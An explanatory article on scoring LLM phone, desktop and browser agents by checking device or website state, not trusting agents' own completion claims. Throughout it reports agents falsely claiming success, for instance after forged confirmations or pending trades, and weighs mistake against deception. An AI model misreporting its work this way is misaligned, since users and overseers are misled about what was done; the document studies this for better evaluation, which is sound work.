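# Checking device state instead of trusting the agent's report when evaluating LLM agents

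## How device agents work and how their runs are scored

A device agent is a program that operates a phone or computer for a user through the same interface a person would use. A large language model (LLM) receives a written request and a view of the current screen, then picks the next tap, swipe or text entry. Older assistants such as Siri and Google Assistant call functions that developers defined in advance, which makes them dependable on a narrow range of requests. An LLM agent can work through the screen alone, so it can attempt tasks in apps that offer no such functions.

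Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each run succeeded. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), a widely used phone benchmark, has 116 tasks across 20 Android apps. The paper's best agent completed 30.6% of them, while people completed 80.0%. By November 2026, *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had reported 86.5% for its own agent on the same tasks.

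Figures like these depend on who or what decides that a task succeeded. An agent usually ends a run by declaring the task done, but it can be wrong. Many evaluators therefore ignore the declaration and write a checker, a program that reads the device's databases, files, settings or screen contents to determine whether the agent reached the goal.

### One task, step by step

Rawles and colleagues use a request similar to "text Jane that I'll be there" to explain what a success signal should measure.

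The phone in such a test is often an emulator, a program that simulates an Android device on an ordinary computer. According to Android Developers' *Run apps on the Android Emulator*, the emulator offers almost all the capabilities of a real device and can even simulate incoming calls and text messages, so Jane only needs to exist as an entry in the contacts list. Some benchmarks use physical phones. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps on real devices, which made it possible to include apps that require a login.

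The agent typically runs on a separate computer and connects to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a command-line tool for controlling and inspecting Android devices. At each step the agent receives a screenshot and the UI tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that Android exposes for accessibility tools such as screen readers. Each entry gives an element's text, its position and properties such as whether a user can tap it. The model chooses one action from a fixed set (tap, long-press, type, scroll, go back, open an app, wait), adb carries it out, and the agent observes the screen again. Because apps take a moment to respond, AndroidWorld can delay the next observation until the screen appears to have stopped changing.

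A run for Jane's message might go like this:

1. The home screen is showing. The agent opens the messaging app.
2. The UI tree lists a button for starting a conversation. The agent taps it.
3. The agent types "Jane" in the recipient field and taps the contact that appears.
4. It types "I'll be there" in the message field.
5. It taps the send button.
6. The next screenshot shows the message in the conversation. The agent declares the task complete.

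The last action changes nothing on the phone. In AndroidWorld, the agent uses an action called "status" to report that the task is in progress, complete or infeasible. *GUIOdyssey* (2025), a dataset of recorded phone tasks, has two closing actions for the same purpose, COMPLETE and IMPOSSIBLE. The agent's declaration that it has finished is called its completion claim, or self-report.

An agent that never claims to be finished keeps going until it uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions allowed for the task. The code repository for Google Research's *AndroidWorld* (2024) sets this budget at roughly twice the number of steps people need on average. The budget can matter a lot. Ying and colleagues held several competing open-source agents to AndroidWorld's limits, about ten steps for a simple task, although the agents' released versions plan for up to roughly 120. Most of these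 agents' failures were runs that hit the limit.

At step 6 the model has only the screen and its own history. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, traces many wrong completion claims to agents confusing three things: issuing an action, seeing a plausible interface, and achieving the result. In Jane's case these would be the tap on "send", the message bubble on the screen, and a sent message addressed to Jane's number. The bubble can appear with a small "not sent" mark beside it, or in a conversation with a different Jane. In some *DevicesWorld* runs, the agent tapped "save" or "send" and claimed completion without looking at the screen again.

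Texting Jane is a state-changing task because a successful run changes the phone's data. In an information task, the agent has to answer a question instead. In one AndroidWorld example, the agent must give a single integer for how many activities of some category the user did this week, according to the exercise-logging app OpenTracks. A successful run can leave the phone's data unchanged, so the evaluator has to check the agent's answer. AndroidWorld provides a separate "answer" action for submitting it, since claiming the task is complete would not answer the question.

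### Five ways to score the run

Suppose the agent has stopped and an evaluator wants to know whether it sent Jane the message. There are five main options.

- Compare the agent's actions with a recorded human demonstration. The evidence is the sequence of taps and typed text. This is cheap once someone has made the recording, but it penalises an agent that reaches the goal by another route.
- Accept the completion claim. This needs no extra work at all, and it carries over every mistake the agent made about its own progress. In the tests by Ying and colleagues, between 5.4% and 14.5% of claims were false, depending on the agent.
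- Ask a person to review the screenshots and actions. People cope well with unexpected routes and wording. But the labour grows with every added agent and task, and a second group of reviewers may not reproduce the first group's verdicts.
- Ask a model judge, meaning another language model that reads the screenshots or logs, or inspects the device itself. It needs no new code for each task. It can also misread the evidence, and Rawles and colleagues considered such judges not fully reliable.
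- Read the end state, the condition of the device and its apps when the agent stops. For Jane's message a checker can search the phone's message database for the right number and text, whatever the agent did or claimed along the way. Somebody has to work out in advance where each app keeps its results, and *AutoEval* (2025) counts this human effort as the main drawback.

Some evaluations combine these methods. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) record a demonstration in *LlamaTouch* but check only whether the agent's run passed through a few essential screens, such as one showing an empty shopping cart. Wu and colleagues write similar conditions about which elements appeared or were tapped during the run.

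### Why matching actions misleads

Early studies of phone agents usually compared the agent's actions with a recorded demonstration. In the simplest version, the agent receives stored screenshots one at a time and predicts the next action, without operating a phone. A script then counts how many predictions match the recording.

A recorded demonstration shows only one way to do a task that people do in many ways. A user can text Jane from the messaging app, from her entry in the contacts app, or from an old conversation with her, and can also mistype a word, delete it and retype it. All of these runs can end with the same message in the same database, but most of them differ from the demonstration at some step.

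Zhang and colleagues give an example from the travel app Expedia, where the agent must find a rental car in a given city, for given dates, under a given price. The agent can apply the three filters in any order, so there are six valid sequences, but a single recording contains only one. Small differences count as errors even when the agent follows the recorded sequence. A recording may mark only part of a button as the correct place to tap, although the whole button works. Searching an app store for "Excel" finds the same app as "Microsoft Excel", but the typed text does not match the recording.

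Four agents attempted the 496 tasks in the collection in live Android environments, and human reviewers passed 121 of the runs. Exact action matching counted none of those 121 as successes. A looser version, which allows extra actions as long as all the recorded ones occur in the right order, counted one.

Both versions nevertheless agreed with the human reviewers on about 94% of runs. The agents of that time failed about 94% of tasks, so a rule that marks nearly every run as a failure looks accurate. The same rule would be right on about one run in seven for an agent that succeeds 86% of the time.

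This test was strict because a run passed only if it matched the entire recorded sequence. Many benchmarks instead report a similarity score, which gives partial credit but doesn't measure whether the agent completed the task. For example, an agent that performs every recorded step except the tap on "send" gets a high similarity score even though Jane never receives the message.

Recording several valid sequences for each task helps somewhat, but *MobiAgent* (2025), which describes this approach, acknowledges that an agent that finds a new valid sequence will still fail. Checking the end state avoids this problem for tasks like Jane's, because every valid sequence leads to the same end state.

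### Claims and outcomes

Once the evaluator judges the outcome separately from the claim, a run can end in four ways.

| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claimed completion** | Correct claim | **False completion** |
| **Agent did not claim completion** | **Unreported success** | Unclaimed failure |

A false completion is a run in which the agent claims to have completed a task that failed. For example, the agent reports that it has texted Jane, but the message is still a draft. An unreported success is a run that reached the goal although the agent never claimed completion. For example, the agent sent the message at step 5 but did not register this and kept opening menus until its budget ran out.

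Falsely reporting completion is usually the worse error for a user, who has no reason to check. Unreported success can also cause harm, since an agent that doesn't detect that it has sent a message may send it again.

Benchmarks have tracked both errors under different names. Wu and colleagues sort every run into the same four cells and call them Success, Early Termination (a false completion), Overdue Termination (an unreported success) and Failure. They count only Success towards an agent's success rate, so the agent must both do the task and recognise that it has done it. *MobileAgentBench* (2024) has one rate for agents that wrongly stop early and another for agents that wrongly carry on. It calls the first the "FN rate", for false negative, which is easy to confuse with the errors a checker makes.

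### When the checker is wrong

The table's columns describe what actually happened on the device. An evaluator who relies on a checker sees only its verdict, which can be wrong in two ways.

A checker false negative is a run that met the goal but that the checker marked as failed. The request to text Jane does not specify the exact words, so an agent might reasonably write "I will be there". A checker that searches for the exact text "I'll be there" would mark the run as failed. AndroidWorld's texting task avoids this problem by specifying both the phone number and the full message.

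A checker false positive is a run that the checker marks as passed even though the agent missed the goal. For example, a checker that looks for the right words in a message but ignores the recipient will pass a message sent to the wrong Jane.

Such mistakes occur in established benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed web and desktop runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. In one run, the agent had to list which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It listed all five correctly, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure. Because the review covered only recorded failures, it can reveal false negatives but cannot estimate false positives.

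Dong and colleagues keep a separate category for broken tasks, which no agent could have completed as written. In one desktop task, the agent had to find the battery percentage on a simulated computer that exposed no battery data. A "failed" verdict there describes the end state accurately but isn't evidence that the agent was at fault.

Checker errors also distort the count of false completions. Ying and colleagues' false-completion rate is the share of completion claims that the benchmark's evaluator judged failed, which is the only practical way to measure it at scale. Suppose an agent claims completion on 100 runs and is right about 90 of them. A checker that correctly fails the other ten but wrongly fails five of the 90 will report 15 false completions. If it instead wrongly passes five of the ten while still failing those five correct runs, it will report the true total of ten, but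 half of the claims it counts as false will be correct.

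## How often agents report success when the task has failed

When an agent replies "done" to the request about Jane, the user wants to know how likely it is that the message was never sent. A developer might instead want to know how often the agent reports success when it fails to send the message. Published studies sometimes report the first rate and sometimes the second. For one phone agent, the first is 8% and the second is about 70%.

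### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Let p be the true success rate, meaning the share of runs that reach the goal. Let s be the chance that the agent claims completion after a success, and f the chance that it claims completion after a failure. A run can produce a claim by succeeding and claiming, which has probability sp, or by failing and claiming, which has probability f(1 − p). Adding these gives the success rate that the agent reports for itself:

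r = sp + f(1 − p)

The term f(1 − p) covers the false completions. Dividing it by r gives the share of claims that are false:

false share of claims = f(1 − p) / r

Users want to know this false share, the fraction of success claims that are false, while developers want to know f, the fraction of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes.

Suppose an agent claims completion after every success and after 70% of its failures. If it succeeds on 30% of tasks, 62% of its claims are false, but if it succeeds on 90%, only 7% are. It misreports the same proportion of its failures in both cases, but has fewer failures in the second. So if the share of false claims falls from one generation of models to the next, this may only reflect greater competence.

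An evaluator who trusts the agent's own count makes an error of

r − p = f(1 − p) − (1 − s)p

False reports of success raise an agent's self-reported success rate and unreported successes lower it, so the two errors can cancel out. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks, and reports success on 80% of those and 20% of the tasks it fails, has a self-reported success rate of 50%. This matches its true rate, even though one in five of its success reports is false.

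### Coati with and without an audit

Ying and colleagues published enough counts for their phone agent, Coati, to estimate both rates. They ran it on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks using Gemini 3.8 Flash, in one trial without VerifyLoop and in three trials with it. VerifyLoop is the part of Coati that checks the effect of each action and audits completion claims.

Without VerifyLoop, Coati claimed completion 112 times and was wrong nine times, so 8.0% of its claims were false. The other 103 claims were correct, and four runs ended without a claim. If all four failed, Coati claimed completion on nine of 13 failures, which makes f 69%. However, the published success rate of 89.7% corresponds to 104 tasks, one more than the number of correct claims. If one of the four unclaimed runs succeeded, Coati claimed completion on nine of 12 failures, which makes f 75%. The extra credit could instead come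 from partial scores, which the success rate includes. These calculations from the published counts put f at roughly seven in ten.

About 92% of this agent's claims were correct, but when it failed, it usually reported success. Its self-reported success rate would have been 96.6% (112 out of 116), about seven points too high.

With VerifyLoop on, 16 of Coati's 299 accepted claims over the three trials were false, or 5.4%. Ying and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about a third. The evidence for a reduction is thin, because the one trial without VerifyLoop had nine false claims and would have had six at a rate of 5.4%. One wrong verdict from a checker would also change that trial's rate by almost a percentage point.

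The change in f looks larger. The average success rate of 86.5% corresponds to about 301 of 348 runs, but only 283 runs ended in a correct accepted claim. The difference of 18 must come from partial credit and from successes for which Coati had no accepted claim. Depending on the mix, 47 to 65 runs failed, and Coati claimed success on 25% to 34% of them. That is well below the seven in ten in the trial without VerifyLoop, although that trial had only about a dozen failures.

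Ying and colleagues also tested two other open-source agents, FinalRun and Midscene, once each on the same tasks with the same model. Both succeeded on about 60% of tasks. FinalRun's claims of success were false 14.5% of the time, and Midscene's 7.5%. Even if each agent claimed all its successes, these figures imply that FinalRun claimed success on at most about 25% of the tasks it failed, and Midscene on at most about 12%. FinalRun's share of false claims is nearly twice that of Coati without VerifyLoop, but its f is much lower.

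Step budgets explain much of this, since most of the two agents' failed runs hit the step limit and ended without a claim. With a larger budget, some of those runs would presumably have ended in claims, true or false. The measured f therefore depends on the step budget as well as the agent.

### What the audit can and cannot see

When Coati reports that a task is complete, a separate model call compares the report with the screen. The model receives the request, the current screen, the last result screen from every other app used in the run, and a log of any operation that Coati repeated over a list. It looks for the values specified in the request, which for Jane's message would be her name and the text. For an information task, it also reads the answer from the final screen.

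If the model rejects the claim, the agent gets the reason and continues the task. If the audit is unavailable, the run ends with the status "unverified". Ying and colleagues added that status after two of the 116 audits in an earlier trial timed out and Coati reported both tasks as done.

The audit is thus a model judge inside the agent. It works from screens, whereas AndroidWorld's checkers can read the state of the apps.

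Over the three trials the audit rejected 61 claims. Coati then solved 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. Many of the rejected claims were probably correct, unless VerifyLoop made the agent claim success far more carelessly. Coati made nine false claims in the trial without VerifyLoop, so three such trials would produce about 27. If all 61 rejected claims were false, the three trials with the audit would have produced 77, including the 16 that the audit missed.

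In a separate test by Ying and colleagues, the agent changed a marketplace app's data correctly, but the audit rejected its claim three times because no single screen showed all six affected items. A wrong rejection adds steps and can turn a success into a reported failure. It is unclear whether this lowers the overall success rate. Coati scored 89.7% in a single trial without VerifyLoop and averaged 86.5% over three trials with it, one of which also scored 89.7%. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between trials, but one trial without VerifyLoop is too few to rule out a small reduction.

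The opposite error occurred in the same marketplace app, which has 40 listings, six of them marked "Sold". Asked to hide every Sold listing, the agent hid one and claimed it had finished. The audit accepted the claim because the other five were further down the list, so nothing on the final screen contradicted it.

Ying and colleagues then changed how Coati handles repeated operations. The model now plans the operation once, and ordinary code applies it to each matching item. The code logs which items it handled and whether it reached the end of the list, and the audit receives this log. All five runs of the task succeeded with this change.

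### When most failures look like successes

Desktop agents can have a much higher f. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ParaGUIBench, a benchmark of 233 tasks such as sorting a folder of office documents or finding the cheapest offer across several shops. It also presents an agent for the benchmark, ParaGUI, in which a planning model divides each task among up to five worker agents. Each worker operates its own desktop, and all share one folder.

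ParaGUI failed 125 tasks. In 111 of those failures (89%), it gave a final answer and reported success. In the other 14, it gave up or ran out of steps. The 89% is a share of failures, so it estimates f and isn't comparable with Coati's 5.4%.

ParaGUI completed 108 tasks. If it reported success on all of them, it made 219 claims of success, of which 111 (51%) were false. If it did not report some of these successes, the false share was higher. Someone relying on ParaGUI's own reports could have put its success rate as high as 94%, when the true rate was 46%.

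Yu and colleagues read through the 111 cases by hand and assigned each one a main cause:

- In 59 cases, a worker got a feasible subtask wrong. It misread a value, clicked in the wrong place, or searched so literally that it reported an existing item as missing.
- In 20 cases, the planner divided the task badly. For example, it told each worker to bookmark the cheapest item in its own shop, and nobody compared the shops.
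- In 13 cases, the workers' results were correct but the planner combined them into a wrong answer.
- In 19 cases, a worker reported success on a task that it had not solved, with no other main cause.

So in 92 of the 111 cases, something else had gone wrong before the false claim, and the agent failed to notice. The design makes this more likely because the planner receives only written summaries from the workers and never sees their screens. In one spreadsheet task, a worker accidentally moved some cells while trying to select them, and then recovered. All four workers reported success, so the planner had no sign that anything was wrong and answered "Done", but the saved files failed the check.

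Agents also differ in how long they work before stopping. Yu and colleagues ran single agents on the same tasks. On the tasks it failed, an agent using Seed-1.8 stopped after 37 steps on average, while one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped after 80. This comparison is rough because the two agents failed different sets of tasks. When Yu and colleagues inspected Seed-1.8's early stops, they found that the agent had confidently claimed completion in most cases and admitted failure in few.

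### Browser agents on uncooperative websites

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built working copies of seven kinds of website, including an email service and an online shop, and wrote 519 tasks for agents to complete on them. Each agent attempted each task once on the normal site and once with a deliberate complication, such as a decoy product, a server error that goes away after a retry, or a message confirming a change that the server never made. A competent user can recover from every complication. A run passes only if the site's stored data contains all the required changes and no forbidden ones.

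Six of the agents read the page as structured text. The other three used some of the same models but saw only screenshots. The table covers the runs with complications.

| Agent | Input | Runs passed | Completion reports that followed a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | text | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | text | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | text | 35.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | text | 15.2% | 85% |
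| Claude Opus 4.7 | text | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | text | 28.1% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | screenshots | 13.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | screenshots | 5.6% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | screenshots | 15.8% | 65% |

Yin and colleagues call the last column the false-positive rate. In statistics, that term usually means the share of failures that are reported as successes, which is f. The column instead gives the share of completion reports that are false.

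This figure is also an upper estimate. The action that ends a run sends the user a message, and Yin and colleagues count every such message as a completion report, even if it doesn't claim success. The agents did, however, have a separate action for declaring a task impossible.

The first four agents in the table ended 99% to 100% of their runs with a completion report, so the share of their reports that are false is almost the same as their failure rate. GPT-5.4, for example, failed 64.9% of its runs, and 65% of its reports followed a failure. A completion report from one of these agents therefore carries almost no information about whether the task succeeded.

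Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a completion report in only about 65% of runs. The published rates imply that they reported completion after roughly half of their failures, compared with nearly all failures for the other four text-based agents. This difference may be due to timeouts rather than more careful reporting, since they were also the slowest of the text-based agents and some of their runs hit the time limit.

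Screen-only agents ended only 38% to 51% of runs with a completion report, because they often could not operate the page and repeated the same action until the run stopped. Their f is lower than that of most text-based agents because many of their failed runs ended without a report, not because they were more honest. The reports they did make were even less reliable than those of the text-based agents.

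The percentages in the table come from conditions that the researchers deliberately made difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of tasks on the normal sites. If it also sent a completion report in nearly every run there, about 28% of those reports would have been false.

Forged confirmations were especially harmful. In 504 of the text-based agents' runs, the site returned a response that indicated success but left its data unchanged, and the agents failed 70% of these runs. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the forged response and reported completion at step 5 without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal site.

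People also failed at times, but less often than the agents. On their first attempt at a subset of 140 tasks, people passed 85% of the runs that mainly required checking the result. The text-based agents passed 20% to 41% of such runs in the full set.

### Reaching the goal without reporting it

The most detailed measurements of unreported success come from environments other than phones. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that move through a simulated house and carry out requests such as turning on a lamp or opening a fridge. Its benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes. The agent sees one first-person image per step and gets no signal that an action has worked. To end an episode properly, it must submit a report, which may be "success", "fail" or the state of an object, such as "open" or "closed".

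Chen and colleagues compare each report with the simulator's hidden state. They publish how often each model submitted a report after failing and how often it submitted no report after reaching the goal. Five of the ten models they analysed most closely appear here.

| Model | Goal reached | Any report submitted | Report after failure | No report after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
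| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 89.5% | 85.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 81.6% | 57.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 48.2% | 42.1% | 42.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 28.3% | 14.1% | 50.4% |

The last two columns are close to f and 1 − s, except that an agent may correctly report "fail" after a failure. This hardly matters for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, which falsely reported "success" in 650 of 748 failed episodes (87%). It matters a lot for GPT-5.4, which did so in only 302 of 708 (43%).

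InternVL3.5-38B, by contrast, submitted no report in 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal. Counting its reports as successes would give it a score of 28%, below its true score of 40%. The same method would give Claude Sonnet 4 a score of 92%, when its true score is 25%.

Slow reporting rarely explains unreported success in VIGIL. When models reported success correctly, they did so on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal. In the episodes where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal but didn't report it, the model mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out.

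Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, but not whether the task was complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in 13.9 percentage points more episodes and reported nearly all of the additional successes. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points, and its rate of correctly reported successes barely changed. So making an agent less likely to claim completion can lower f without making it better at judging when it has finished.

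Qwen3-VL-32B shows the opposite tradeoff. A version that reasons at length before acting left 6.8% of its successes unreported, down from 42.3%, but submitted a report after 55.0% of its failures, up from 42.1%.

Benchmarks differ in whether they give an agent credit for completing a task without reporting success. VIGIL's main score requires both the right state and the right report, and MobileBench-OL also gives no credit for an unreported success. Yin and colleagues score only the final data, so an agent that completes the task and then acts aimlessly until time runs out still passes. Success rates under the two rules aren't directly comparable.

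### Why agents claim completion too early

Many agents never look at the result before they report. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list poor self-checking as one of three recurring failures among desktop agents that work through the screen. They don't give it a separate percentage because each case also involved another failure, such as missing a control or doing steps in the wrong order. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding in ParaGUI that the agent makes an ordinary mistake and no later step catches it.

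Telling the agent to check is apparently not enough to prevent false success reports. The instructions for the text-based browser agents already said to verify the task before sending the final message. When Chen and colleagues removed two warnings against premature success reports from VIGIL's instructions, the rate of correctly reported successes changed by at most 4.8 percentage points across 20 open-weight configurations.

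A check built into the agent's software can't be skipped so easily. Besides its final audit, Coati's faster mode has a check that runs before the agent taps buttons such as "submit" or "send". In one test, the task was to order three copies of an item, but the quantity on the form was still two. The check caught the error before the order went out, whereas the final audit could only have caught it afterwards.

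Sometimes looking again at the same screen would not help, because it doesn't show the result. Ying and colleagues found several such cases among the AndroidWorld tasks that Coati usually failed:

- The agent tapped the camera's shutter button and the app did not respond. The viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo, so the audit accepted the claim.
- The agent tapped the end of the brightness slider. The slider looked full, but the stored setting was slightly below the maximum.
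- The agent had to find the time of a meeting. It found the right event but ended on a screen that showed the date and hid the time, and it answered with the wrong hour.

An agent could catch the missing photo by opening the gallery. The brightness error is harder to catch because, according to Ying and colleagues, no screen shows that the setting is too low. A checker can catch it by reading the setting directly.

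Some success reports seem to have little to do with the state of the task. In VIGIL, between 65% and 88% of each model's false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had not moved closer to the target, changed a relevant object or met any other part of the goal. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have misjudged the situation or may use the report as a default way to end the episode, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The same explanations could apply to browser agents that end practically every run with a completion report and to agents that report impossible tasks as done.

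### Mistake or deception

A false report of success misleads the user whatever its cause, but calling it deception implies that the agent recognized the failure and reported success anyway. The studies here record the agent's report and the state of the device, website or simulated house, and these alone can't show whether a false report was a lie or an honest mistake.

Some cases are much easier to explain as mistakes than as lies. The five unhidden listings were off screen, and the forged confirmations were designed to look real. VIGIL also has episodes that only require the agent to report the state of an object that is in view from the start. In one, the model Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported a closed microwave door as open, and lying about that would have had no obvious benefit.

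Other cases are less clear, because the evidence of failure was available. Yin and colleagues describe a task on a simulated trading site in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell one holding and buy another. The site marked the orders as pending, and neither went through, but the agent told the user that it had sold the shares and that both orders had been placed successfully. It may have ignored the pending status or misunderstood it, and the final message doesn't show which.

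The agent's written reasoning offers a little more evidence about whether false reports are mistakes or deception. Yin and colleagues classified 1,887 failed runs in which the agent ended by reporting completion although a required change was missing. In 1,454 of them (77%), its last piece of reasoning contained a word such as "saved", "submitted" or "confirmed". This suggests the reasoning usually agreed with the report, as one would expect if the agent was mistaken. But a keyword search is crude. It would count "not saved" as a match, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Stronger evidence of deception would be a run in which the agent wrote that the task had failed and then told the user it had succeeded. The published counts don't separate out such runs, so we can't tell from them how common they are.

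## How a state checker runs a task from setup to verdict

To count false reports of success, an evaluator needs a verdict that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. AndroidWorld often produces that verdict with a few lines of code. The code can be short because the benchmark prepares the phone beforehand so that a simple check will separate success from failure.

Rawles and colleagues wrote each state-changing task as a class, a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that use it. The classes share an interface called TaskEval, which consists of a request with blanks and functions that fill the blanks, set up the phone, check the result and clean up.

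### One text message from start to finish

The SendSms task asks the agent to text a given message to a given number. The number and message here are invented, but the steps follow the task's published pseudocode.

1. The program starts a random number generator from a seed, a number that determines everything the generator will produce. It draws the phone number 555-0142 and the message "Meet at noon".
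2. It puts both into the blanks of the request, which now asks the agent to text "Meet at noon" to 555-0142 using the app Simple SMS Messenger.
3. It resets the phone's clock and deletes every message in the phone's message database.
4. The agent receives the request and operates the phone until it stops or uses up its step budget.
5. The checker reads the message database and searches for a row with the number 555-0142 and the text "Meet at noon".
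6. It returns 1 if such a row exists and 0 if not.
7. The program clears the message database again.

Step 3 prevents false passes. If the program left old messages in place and an evaluator ran the task twice with the same seed, the second run would get the same number and message as the first. The first run's text would still be in the database, so an agent that did nothing would pass.

Cleaning up at step 7 wouldn't prevent this on its own, because a run that crashes may never reach that step. Cleanup mainly protects other tasks. For example, another AndroidWorld task requires the agent to reply to the most recent text message, and a leftover message could change which one that is.

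The check confirms that the right message exists, but not that the agent sent no others. Under the published pseudocode, an agent that first texted a stranger and then sent the right message would still pass.

### Fixing the phone, the apps and the date

Every standard AndroidWorld run uses an emulated Pixel 6 phone with Android 13, which fixes the versions of the built-in apps. The open-source apps also come in fixed versions, from the F-Droid repository. At the start of each task, the program sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023.

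The clock matters because many requests depend on the date. One asks the agent to create a calendar event for tomorrow, another to delete all events on "this" Thursday or another weekday, and another to say how many to-do items are due next week. With a fixed clock, "tomorrow" is always October 16. On a phone with the real date, the agent and the checker could use different dates if a run began shortly before midnight.

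Even with a fixed clock, time zones can cause errors. An app may store a time in UTC but display it in local time, so a checker that compares the stored value with the request can be hours off. For this reason, the checkers for the to-do app Tasks.org in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several kinds of device, account for the phone's time zone.

App versions matter because a checker relies on details users don't see, such as the name of a database table or the folder where an app saves its notes. An update that renamed a column could make the checker fail every run, including the correct ones. An update could also move a button, which would make scores from before and after the update hard to compare.

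Rawles and colleagues also chose apps that need no login and can store their data on the phone, so the program can erase and rewrite that data before each run. It could not easily do this with data stored on a company's server. This choice excludes many of the most popular apps, but it doesn't necessarily make the benchmark easier, since open-source apps often have less polished interfaces and fewer shortcuts.

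### Why the setup plants irrelevant records

In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must delete a named expense from the app Pro Expense. Suppose the expense is called "Taxi" and the setup puts no other expenses in the app. An agent that deletes the taxi expense and an agent that deletes everything it can find would both leave an empty list, so no check of that list could distinguish the two runs.

The setup therefore adds records that the agent should leave alone, which Rawles and colleagues call "noise". Suppose the app instead starts with these four invented expenses:

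| Row | Expense | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taxi | $18.00 |
| 2 | Airport taxi | $42.00 |
| 3 | Groceries | $63.50 |
| 4 | Concert | $35.00 |

An evaluator could write a check that tests only whether row 1 is gone, or a stricter one that also tests whether rows 2 to 4 are unchanged. They give different verdicts on some runs:

| What the agent did | Is row 1 gone? | Is row 1 gone and the rest unchanged? |
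|---|---|---|
| Deleted row 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Deleted row 2 by mistake | Fail | Fail |
| Deleted rows 1 and 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Deleted all four rows | Pass | Fail |
| Deleted row 1 and changed the groceries to $6.35 | Pass | Fail |

Noise makes even the simpler check more useful, because an agent that confuses the two taxi expenses now fails. It could not have made that mistake in a list with one entry. But the simpler check passes every run in which the agent deletes the target along with something else. The stricter check catches those runs by comparing the final rows with a copy that the program saved before the agent started.

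In AndroidWorld's published pseudocode, a deletion task succeeds as long as the target calendar events or file no longer exist. The pseudocode summarizes each check in one line, so the code that actually runs may be stricter.

Some requests specify what must remain. In one task, the agent has to remove duplicate expenses but keep at least one copy of each. A check that only tested for remaining duplicates would pass an agent that deleted every expense.

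Noise has to be different enough from the target. If the setup generated a second expense called "Taxi", the request would become ambiguous and even a careful agent could fail. AndroidWorld's information tasks have explicit exclusion conditions to prevent this. When the question is which events the user has on a certain date, the setup may not place any noise event on that date, because it would change the correct answer.

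Noise also makes tasks longer. In AndroidWorld, the step budget for deleting one recipe is 10 without noise and 20 with it, and the budget for deleting several rises from 24 to 34. Budgets are about twice the number of steps people need, so deleting one recipe among others took people roughly ten steps instead of five.

### Rules in place of stored answers

Each random draw of a request's details has a different correct end state, so an evaluator can't do the task once by hand, save the resulting database row and compare every later run with it. According to Rawles and colleagues, writing checks that stay valid for every draw takes significantly more effort than generating the random details.

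For SendSms the solution is easy. The checker receives the same number and message that the program put into the request, so the two always match. In other tasks the checker has to calculate something:

- For an event on "this Thursday", it must work out the date from the phone's clock.
- For a request to merge three notes in a given order, it must join their original contents in that order, with a new line between them.
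- For a playlist lasting between 45 and 50 minutes, it must add up the lengths of whichever songs the agent chose.

The playlist task would need a rule even if its details never changed, because many combinations of songs can last between 45 and 50 minutes and a stored playlist would match only one of them.

Information tasks also use rules. The program plants the records, then computes the expected answer by applying a simple function, such as a count or a sum, to the relevant ones. Comparing that answer with the agent's wording raises separate problems.

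A wrong rule can spoil every version of a task, whereas a wrong stored answer spoils only one. A rule can also work for most versions and fail on a few, for example when a random message contains an apostrophe that the database query doesn't handle. An evaluator who tests the checker on a single version could easily miss this.

Some requests, such as "Take one photo" and "Turn wifi off", have no blanks and are the same in every run. The request to remove duplicate expenses never changes either, but if the setup picks different expenses each time, a checker can't rely on a stored list of them.

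### Why one draw is not enough

The details that the seed selects can make a task easy or impossible for a particular agent. Rawles and colleagues ran their agent M3A, using GPT-4 Turbo and the UI tree, on all 116 tasks with three seeds, and it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores equals eight tasks, although the agent, model and task templates were the same. The paper's headline figure of 30.6% comes from a single seed, while these three runs average 29.0%.

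GPT-4 Turbo is outdated, but the experiment shows how the variation arises. The researchers ran each of five tasks 20 times with the same seed and 20 times with different seeds. M3A never succeeded at adding an expense or editing a note with the same seed. It succeeded at both fairly often with different seeds, and the difference was statistically significant for each task.

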